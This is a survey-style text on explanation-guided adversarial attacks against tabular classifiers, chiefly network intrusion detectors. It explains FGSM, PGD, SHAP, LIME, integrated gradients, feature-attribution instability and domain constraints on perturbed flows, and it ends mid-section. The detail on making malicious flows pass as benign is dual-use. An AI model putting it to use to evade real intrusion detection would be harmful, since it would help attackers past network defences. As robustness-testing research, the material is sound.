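# Explanation-guided adversarial attacks under domain constraints

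## Adversarial examples, attribution scores and the claim that joins them

An explanation-guided adversarial attack is a way to make a machine-learning model err. The attacker scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's prediction, then uses those scores to decide which parts to change. The technique combines research on inputs that cause model errors with research on explaining predictions. It most interests people who test models on structured records, such as network logs or credit applications, where an altered record must still describe something that could exist.

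Many intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of attack, classify flows. A flow is one connection between two machines, summarised as numbers such as its duration, packet count and packet sizes. Suppose the classifier labels one flow malicious, and an explanation tool ranks duration, mean packet length and packets per second above the other features. A tester wants to know whether changing those three numbers would flip the label to benign.

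*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies four common explanation methods to network intrusion alerts. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) contrasts feature rankings with counterfactual explanations, which present a new record that the model would classify as normal. A tester who has only a ranking still needs to find such a record, and a guided attack assumes that the ranking will shorten the search.

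### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. If $x$ is the original input, the altered one is $x + \delta$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Almost any model will change its answer if the input changes enough, so the interesting cases are those where $\delta$ is small. The budget is the largest perturbation allowed, usually a bound $\varepsilon$ on a norm of $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three norms that attack papers mostly use:

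- $L_0$ counts the features that changed, however far each one moved.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which can stay small when many features change slightly.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, with no limit on how many features change.

The perturbation $(0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4)$ thus has an $L_0$ norm of 2, an $L_2$ norm of 0.5 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.4.

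A norm budget means little until the features share a scale, since a packet count and a duration in microseconds have different units. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) rescales the features of four public datasets by their minimum and maximum, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets a duration change by up to a tenth of its range. For images, the norms approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. People don't view flow records as they do images, so on tabular data the budget stands for something vaguer, roughly how far an attacker can push a feature before the change becomes difficult or conspicuous.

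An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one label chosen in advance. For a malicious flow and a model with two labels, the two goals are the same. They differ when successes are counted over a whole dataset, because an untargeted count can include benign flows that the model now flags as malicious, and an intruder gains little from those. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes from malicious to benign.

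The attacker's knowledge matters as much. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and justifies this assumption as a test against the worst case. To compute a perturbation, the essential knowledge is the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label, and having only the label makes the attack harder. NIST also recognises a gray-box range in between, where an attacker might know which features the system extracts but not the model's parameters. NIST considers this assumption important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

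### Two gradient attacks

A gradient attack follows the gradient of the model's loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

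Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down. The attack consists of a single step, which moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in its direction. A targeted version replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

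The method discards the gradient's size because the $L_\infty$ budget lets each feature move by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so moving one feature less doesn't let another move more. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a linear model with weights $w$. The perturbation changes the model's score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is largest when $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ features and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the score then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. The method is exact for logistic regression. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% error to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. For a neural network, the method is optimal only for a linear approximation of the loss around $x$.

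Under an $L_2$ budget, the best step on a linear model is proportional to the gradient, so it depends on the size of each component as well as its sign. An $L_0$ budget limits how many features the attack can change, so a ranking of features looks most useful there.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step in smaller strides. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

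$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. In each round it takes the gradient at the current point $x^t$, not at the original input, and moves by a step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, which for an $L_\infty$ budget just means clipping each feature. The attacker can run the whole procedure again from other starting points, in case one run got stuck.

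Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack with access only to the gradients of the loss will not find much better maxima than PGD. Their evidence comes from images and $L_\infty$ budgets, but the formula does not require $\mathcal{S}$ to be a norm ball. The rules of a network flow could also define $\mathcal{S}$, though finding the nearest allowed point would then be harder than clipping.

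### Three ways to score a feature

An attribution score measures how much a feature contributed to one prediction, relative to a baseline. Three methods produce most of the scores that guided attacks use.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME generates altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the weighted outputs and uses the coefficients as attribution scores. Because LIME needs only outputs and no gradients, it works on any classifier that accepts queries.

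Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the features and the payout is the prediction. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

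The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features already present. The fraction weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a two-feature example that can be worked by hand. The model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. The input is $(1, 3)$, and an absent feature takes the value 0.

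| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | min(0, 0) = 0 |
| $x_1$ only | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| $x_2$ only | min(0, 3) = 0 |
| both | min(1, 3) = 1 |

Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is added first contributes 0, and the other contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2. The scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the output with both features present and the output with both absent.

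The example required a definition of "absent". For SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. Computing them exactly requires going through every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software estimates the scores. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted regression much like LIME's and also needs only the model's outputs.

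In practice, many implementations fill in absent features from reference data, ignoring the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this shortcut and the conditional definition agree in general only when the features are independent. Flow features are not independent, since any two of duration, packet count and packet rate determine the third. Two testers may therefore report different SHAP values for the same flow.

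Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does need gradients. It takes a baseline input $x'$, a reference such as a black image or a row of zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to $x$, adding up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the two-feature model with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. Only $x_1$ has a non-zero gradient along this line, so it receives the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ receives 0.

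For the same model, input and baseline, Shapley values split the credit evenly and integrated gradients give it all to one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Formal axioms do not settle the choice either, because the right method depends on which axioms one wants. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients has certain properties, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later proved that the method is unique under four different sets of axioms.

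### Attacks that use explanations and attacks that falsify them

Guided attacks are easy to confuse with attacks on explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) gives notation that distinguishes them, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is the explanation. An ordinary adversarial example $x'$ changes the prediction, so that $f(x') \neq f(x)$, and a guided attack is one way of finding it. An attack that falsifies an explanation changes $g$ but leaves the prediction nearly unchanged, so that $f(x') \approx f(x)$. It misleads the analyst or auditor who reads the explanation.

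Attackers can also use explanations for other purposes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, describes using them to reconstruct a model or to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. A tester running a guided attack doesn't need to do either, and doesn't have to obtain explanations from anyone else. In *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), an early guided attack, the tester computes them locally as part of the robustness test.

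Research on falsified explanations suggests that a small change to an input can rearrange the attribution scores without changing the prediction. In a guided attack, the ranking a tester computed at the start may therefore be out of date after the first few changes.

### The argument in four premises

Amich and Eshete put the case for guidance in terms of waste. An attack should make the changes likely to cause a misclassification and skip those that contribute nothing. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to universal perturbations, where one fixed perturbation must work on many different inputs. They argue that attributions can steer a limited budget towards "influential and permissible features". Written out, the argument has four premises:

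1. The features with the highest scores are the ones the model relies on for this prediction.
2. Changing those features moves the output further, per unit of budget, than changing others would.
3. An attacker can change them without breaking a domain constraint, meaning a condition that every real input meets, such as a range, a data type or a relation between features.
4. A gradient attack does not already find the same changes.

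If all four premises hold, a guided attack should have a higher valid success rate (the share of attempts that fool the model and satisfy every domain constraint) than a gradient attack with the same budget. Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to show that guided attacks work, but the usual claim is that they work better than gradient attacks, which also requires premise 4.

Attribution methods are designed to make Premise 1 true, and analysts already rely on it when they investigate alerts. But the methods disagree. On one neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a public intrusion dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.137 between the LIME and SHAP scores, so testers guided by the two methods would often start with different features of the same flow. Explanation methods also query the model on flows that cannot exist, which may cause bad scores, according to the same audit.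 The straight-line path used by integrated gradients, for example, can pass through a record that is half TCP and half UDP. A score may then reflect how the model behaves on flows that no attacker could send.

The second premise assumes more about a score than its definition guarantees. A score compares the input with a baseline that may be far away, while the budget permits only a small move from the input. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives feature $i$ a SHAP value of $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, whereas the gradient is $w_i$ alone. The value of a good ranking also depends on the kind of budget. Under an $L_0$ budget, leaving one feature unchanged lets the attack change another, so a good ranking is very useful. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each feature separately, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow any more change to the others.

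Premise 3 is partly false for the tester's three features. Packets per second is a derived feature, equal to packets divided by time, so nobody can change it without changing one of those. The attack by Zhang and colleagues alters modifiable features, recomputes derived ones and leaves fixed ones unchanged. A high score on a derived feature can therefore guide an attacker only indirectly, through the features that determine it.

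Such rules also make gradient attacks less successful. El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked a neural network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and then repaired the altered flows to obey their rules. FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7% to 51.5%, and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. More than half of the attempts still worked, even though neither attack used the rules in its search.

The two lines of research disagree about premise 4. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) defend it in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, arguing that a SHAP-based attack can leave unimportant pixels untouched because SHAP values give the magnitude of each pixel's influence, while FGSM uses only a sign. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture counts against the premise, at least for attacks whose scores come from gradients of the loss. The conjecture does not cover a random forest, which has no useful gradient,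 or a black-box attacker who cannot compute one.

Gradient-based attacks can also respect domain constraints, so this alone does not distinguish explanation-guided attacks from them. Before adding attribution scores, Zhang and colleagues already mask out every feature an attacker cannot modify in the gradient-based version of their attack. To show an advantage, explanation guidance would have to outperform a gradient-based attack under the same constraints.

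## Influence and sensitivity are different quantities

An attribution score measures a feature's influence on the output relative to a baseline input, while the gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The first two premises of a guided attack together overlook this difference, because they treat a high score as a sign that changing the feature will change the output a lot. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats measuring influence and measuring sensitivity as different tasks. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, also distinguishes them, because a model can be sensitive to a feature that mattered little to the prediction being explained. Confusing the two hurts an attacker, as models small enough to work through by hand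 show.

### A linear model with three features

Suppose a detector's score for "malicious" is $f(a, b, c) = 4a + 2b + c$, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The input $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.5)$ scores 2.7. With a baseline of zeros, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its value.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
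| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution score | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Drop in $f$ from lowering it by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Largest drop in $f$ within [0, 1] | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Largest rise in $f$ within [0, 1] | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A tester who wants to lower $f$ and may move one feature by 0.1 should choose $a$, which the gradient ranks first and the attribution scores rank last. If the tester may instead move one feature anywhere in its range, the best choice is $b$, because it can be lowered much further. The attribution scores correctly rank $b$ first in this case, while the gradient still ranks $a$ first. To raise $f$ within the same range, the best choice is $a$, which has the steepest slope and can be raised the furthest. A tester who followed the attribution scores would pick $b$ and gain 0.2 instead of 3.6.

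The attribution scores do better only when the best move takes a feature to its baseline value, here zero, because each score in this model is exactly the drop in $f$ from setting that feature to zero. With a baseline of $(1, 1, 1)$, the scores become −3.6, −0.2 and −0.5, which are the possible rises in $f$ with their signs reversed. With a baseline of $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, they are −1.6, 0.8 and 0. A tester who ranked these by absolute size would start with $a$, which can lower $f$ by only 0.4, and ignore $c$, which can lower it by 0.5. A baseline chosen to explain a prediction to an analyst may therefore be a poor choice for planning an attack.

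The gradient's error is easy to correct by multiplying each slope by the distance the feature can move. For lowering $f$, the products are $4 \times 0.1$, $2 \times 0.9$ and $1 \times 0.5$, which equal the attribution scores with a zero baseline. A gradient attack that accounts for the range of each feature would therefore also choose $b$, without any explanation method.

### The best direction for a small step

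The gradient's advantage over short distances holds well beyond linear models. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at $x$. For a small perturbation, the change in output is approximately $g \cdot \delta$. Under an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change:

$$|g \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if $\delta$ points along or against the gradient and has length $\varepsilon$. The best small step for lowering $f$ is therefore $-\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$. A step of the same length at an angle $\theta$ to this one produces only $\cos\theta$ times the change.

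Some guidance rules multiply each component of the gradient by that feature's attribution score. In the example, this turns the direction $(4, 2, 1)$ into $(1.6,\ 3.6,\ 0.5)$. With a budget of 0.1, the plain gradient step lowers $f$ by 0.458 and the reweighted step lowers it by 0.355, or 77% as much. Stepping in proportion to the attribution scores alone lowers it by 0.298, or 65%. Better scores would not help, because any weights that change the direction make the decrease in $f$ smaller.

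*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) proves the corresponding result for other norms. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the best small step follows the sign of each gradient component, as FGSM does, and the change in loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the components' absolute values. In the example, a budget of 0.1 per feature lowers $f$ by 0.7. An attack that left $c$ unchanged because of a low score would lower $f$ by only 0.6, since the unused budget for $c$ can't be transferred to other features.

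How small a step must be depends on how sharply the function bends. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The linear approximation is then wrong by at most $M\varepsilon^2/2$, and the gradient step is sure to beat a rival at angle $\theta$ as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\|g\|_2\,(1 - \cos\theta)}{M}$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for a step of finite size, but the first-order term dominated in their experiments. Those experiments used image classifiers, and a detector trained on flow records may be more nonlinear.

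Explanation guidance could still win in several situations that the result doesn't cover:

- The step is large. When $M\varepsilon$ is comparable to $\|g\|_2$, the slope at the starting point no longer determines the best direction.
- The attacker can change only a few features but can move each of them a long way. The room to move then matters as much as the slope, which is why $b$ beat $a$ in the example.
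- The input must satisfy domain constraints. The steepest direction may lead straight to an impossible flow, so the best permitted direction is a different one.
- There is no usable gradient, as with a random forest or a black-box attacker.
- The gradient attack searches badly. If PGD takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size, it may stop far from the best perturbation in its budget, and almost any change to the search could then improve it.

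None of these situations favours attribution scores over PGD, which recomputes its gradient after every step and can also satisfy constraints. The case for attribution is stronger where the gradient is missing or zero.

### A saturated model

Let $f(a, b) = \min(a + b,\ 1)$, with both features between 0 and 1, and take the input $(1, 1)$. The sum is 2, so a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1. Both partial derivatives are therefore zero and give no direction for an FGSM step.

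Attribution methods still detect both features. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the output rises until the halfway point and then stays flat. Each feature's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5. Their Shapley values are also 0.5, because in either order the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) presents this as a reason to use integrated gradients in safety-critical diagnostics, because adding up gradients along a path preserves information that saturation hides at the input.

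The scores do not show the most important fact for an attack, however, which is that both features must change together. Lowering either $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect, even if it goes to 0. The output falls only if both features change and their combined reduction is greater than 1. A tester who worked down the ranking one feature at a time, undoing every change that had no effect, would never lower the output. The linear model $0.5a + 0.5b$ has the same scores at $(1, 1)$, but any reduction in either feature lowers its output.

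PGD can sometimes get past the flat region because it starts from random points. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.6 and values kept between 0 and 1, one random start in 18 lands where $a + b < 1$, and from there following the gradient lowers the output. Forty starts have about a 90% chance of including at least one such point. Guidance could reduce the number of restarts needed, but only if the guidance rule moves both features together. With a budget of 0.5 or less, no attack can lower the output.

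A milder kind of saturation appears in any confident classifier that turns a raw score into a probability. A raw score of 10 becomes a probability of 0.99995, where the slope is only about 0.00005. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the small slope doesn't affect it unless the computer rounds the slope to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the problem by using the raw class scores. A gradient attack that fails against a confident model may therefore need a different loss function rather than guidance from an explanation.

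### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The capped model and the linear one have identical scores but respond differently when one feature changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

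SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

With a single feature, completeness means that the feature's score equals the output at $x$ minus the expected output over the baseline, so the score doesn't depend on the slope at $x$. Suppose $x$ is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Model A is the straight line $f(t) = t$. Model B climbs from 0 to 0.6 at $t = 0.4$ and then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at $x$, so both give the feature a score of 0.5. Their gradients at $x$ distinguish them, since the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, and raising the feature slightly therefore raises A's output and lowers B's.

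Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near $x$, some model in the class has both. A tester who sees only the score therefore cannot reliably tell two behaviours apart. No rule based on the score can guarantee a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate across all models in the class, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

The theorem's first condition is that the feature can vary over an interval around $x$ and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the tester asks about. A baseline of zeros or a set of training records usually meets the baseline requirement. The proof assumes continuous features, and the researchers expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes yes-or-no flags. The second condition is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near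 $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the standard methods recover their behaviour correctly.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, but later papers sometimes misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, describes it as a proof that no method can satisfy both properties, although SHAP and integrated gradients do.

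It is also a worst-case result, and a trained detector may not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about more typical models. The first is a calculation for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under mild assumptions about the baseline, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. These curves are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the problem doesn't require a complicated model.

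The second is an experiment with neural networks. On each of five small tabular datasets, the researchers trained ten networks and sampled 20 test records. They varied each numerical feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions to find its true effect. They then used the attribution scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether changing it would have a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

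The test of direction was harsh in one respect, because it ignored whether each feature was above or below its baseline. In a linear model a feature's score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the score and the weight have opposite signs when the feature is below its baseline. The researchers had centred the features around zero, so with a baseline of zeros even a linear model's exact scores would have pointed the wrong way for roughly half of the values. Setting the baseline to each feature's minimum removes this ambiguity. With that change the results generally improved, though they often remained close to guessing. A guidance rule that relies on the sign of a score needs the same precaution.

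Gradients, too, are informative only under some assumptions about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be to a less complex set. By this standard, a gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the model is assumed to have small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree is assumed to be shallow. The comparison between gradient steps and their alternatives needed a similar assumption, the bound $M$ on curvature.

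These theorems are a bigger problem for an auditor than for an attacker. An auditor may have no way to check a score, while an attacker can change the feature, run the model and look at the output, so a misleading score wastes some queries. The theorems remove any general guarantee that following SHAP or integrated gradients beats trying features in random order, but they don't prove that guided attacks fail.

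Testing directly whether a model reacts to a feature can also take few evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues derive how many random evaluations are needed. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can shift the output by 1%. By their formula, five evaluations detect such an effect with a probability of 92%. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a probability above 90%. For comparison, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP on a ten-feature credit dataset with 1,024 feature combinations and 100 background records, which comes to about 100,000 evaluations per explanation. A fair test of explanation-guided attacks would have to count the evaluations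 used to compute the explanations.

### Unstable scores and disagreement between methods

Hwang and colleagues tested whether SHAP ranks features the same way on repeated runs. They kept the model and the input fixed and drew a new random sample of 100 background records for each of five runs. For one rejected applicant in German Credit, a public loan dataset, two runs had no feature in common among their top three. Some of the variation between runs may come from SHAP's own sampling of feature combinations, which the researchers could not fully control.

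How often this happens depends on the data. For a neural network on German Credit, the top feature overall ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a much larger loan dataset, the top feature overall ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, and two runs produced different top features 42.9% of the time. A better way of sampling the background reduced this to 32.0%. Considering only confident predictions doesn't solve the problem either, because on Give Me Some Credit the rankings for several kinds of model varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

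The scores changed very little, but many features had nearly equal scores, so the rankings changed. A guidance rule that takes the top three features may therefore select different ones on each run, while a rule that uses the size of the scores would change its steps only slightly. Amich and Eshete included a stability test for their attack, EG-Booster.

One way to make the rankings repeatable is to replace the random background with a fixed summary of the data. Hwang and colleagues tried a summary based on clusters of similar records. It greatly reduced the variation between runs, so a tester who checks only for repeatability would choose it, but the rankings moved away from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the clustered rankings differed substantially from that reference in their top three features, compared with 6% with random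 sampling.

Retraining adds another source of variation, especially when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, study models built from many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Suppose two features carry almost the same information. The first tree has to split on one of them, and a tiny numerical difference decides which. That split removes much of the shared signal, and what is left slightly favours the feature already chosen. This advantage grows over many trees, so SHAP gives most of the credit to one feature for an essentially arbitrary reason. On a breast cancer dataset, where tumour radius, perimeter and area measure similar things, the stability of the feature rankings was 0.376 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Averaging the scores of many independently trained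 models raised it to 0.925.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same researchers prove that no method can remove this problem entirely. When two features are interchangeable, some equally good models rely more on one and some on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the model is retrained, unless it declares the two features tied. They checked the proof by computer and also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

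The theorem concerns overall rankings across retrained models, so it matters more to a black-box attacker who trains and explains a substitute model than to a white-box tester. The tester attacks one fixed model and needs to know which features that model relies on, even if its reliance on them is arbitrary. The attacker's substitute may rely on packet count where the real detector relies on byte count, even if both are equally accurate. Averaging over many substitutes would at least show which features are interchangeable.

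Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. In intrusion detection, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of four datasets. The average rank correlation was between 0.256 and 0.309, and the top five features overlapped by 17% to 32%. Many of those pairs also differed in the model they explained, so the explanation methods are responsible for only part of the disagreement. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, or baseline. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, applied to the same neural network with the same rule for choosing the baseline, reached correlations above 0.9 on three of the datasets. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods may thus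 come from different choices of baseline.

If methods disagree, a tester might want to use the most accurate one. A common measure of accuracy is faithfulness. To compute it, the tester replaces some features with baseline values and checks whether the output changes most when the replaced features had high scores. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* reports average faithfulness correlations for 2,000 alerts, all from one neural network. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report a similar but not identical measure for their neural network, averaged over four datasets.

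| Method | Alert classification | Audit of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The two studies rank the methods differently. DeepLIFT comes first in one and third in the other, while integrated gradients moves from last to second. A tester therefore cannot expect the top method in a published ranking to be the best for another detector. Faithfulness also measures the effect of setting a feature to its baseline value, which is the one thing attribution scores measured well in the linear example. A method could score perfectly on faithfulness and still be a poor guide for small steps.

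### Scores from impossible flows

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that if an explanation method queries only flows that obey the declared rules, two models that respond identically to those queries must get the same explanation. If the method also queries impossible flows, the explanations may differ even though the models behave identically on every flow that could exist.

One of the audit's examples shows that raw gradients have the same weakness. Suppose the rules require a feature $v$ to be 0. The models $f(u, v) = 0$ and $g(u, v) = v$ then agree on every permitted input. The gradient of $f$ is $(0, 0)$ and that of $g$ is $(0, 1)$, so a gradient attack on $g$ would try to increase $v$, which the rules forbid.

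To test how much this matters, the researchers built versions of four explanation methods that take the rules into account. Their version of LIME draws its altered copies from realistic values and repairs any that break a rule. In six of twelve comparisons, ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run, while the rule-aware version had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs. The faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with a neural network. On one dataset it went from 0.49 to −0.30, which means that features with higher scores now tended to have smaller effects.

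These results show that LIME's apparent reliability depended heavily on which flows it used, but they don't show that the rule-aware scores are better. For the neural network, LIME's average faithfulness fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and the faithfulness test replaces features with average values that may break the rules. The rule-aware version also changed both the sampling and the repair, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

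The audit also measured how long scores stay valid once an attack begins. El-Mahmoud and colleagues computed the scores before and after an FGSM attack with repair and compared the two sets by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Similarity at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Similarity at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.316 |
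| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.285 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.204 | −0.069 |
| LIME | 0.043 | 0.160 |

When the attack could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range, little of the original guidance was left for any of the four methods. This is striking for DeepLIFT, which the study of alert classification had found to be by far the most stable method when comparing an alert with its close neighbours. Stability among ordinary neighbours evidently does not carry over to adversarial changes. An attack could recompute its scores after each step, but this would require more computation each time.

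The researchers also compared the features with the highest scores to the features that the attack had changed, which bears directly on the second premise. For SHAP, the overlap was 0.000 for both the top feature and the top three. For LIME, it was 0.064 for the top feature and 0.200 for the top three. These figures indicate that the features with the most influence were largely different from the ones the detectors were most sensitive to. However, FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero gradient, so the figures depend on which changes count, and they do not prove that an attack on SHAP's top features would have failed. Taking the rules into account raised the overlap to 0.152 and 0.384 for LIME, and to 0.038 and 0.122 for SHAP.

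## What makes a changed input possible

A changed record is possible if some real flow, loan application or web page would produce it. A tester usually has only the record, so the practical test is a list of rules that every real record obeys. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, call this list $\Omega$ and define the allowed perturbations of an input $x$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}$$

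The first condition is the usual perturbation budget. If the list of constraints is good enough, the second condition excludes the impossible flows that distorted attribution scores in the audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues.

### Kinds of constraint

Most rules on such a list belong to one of four kinds:

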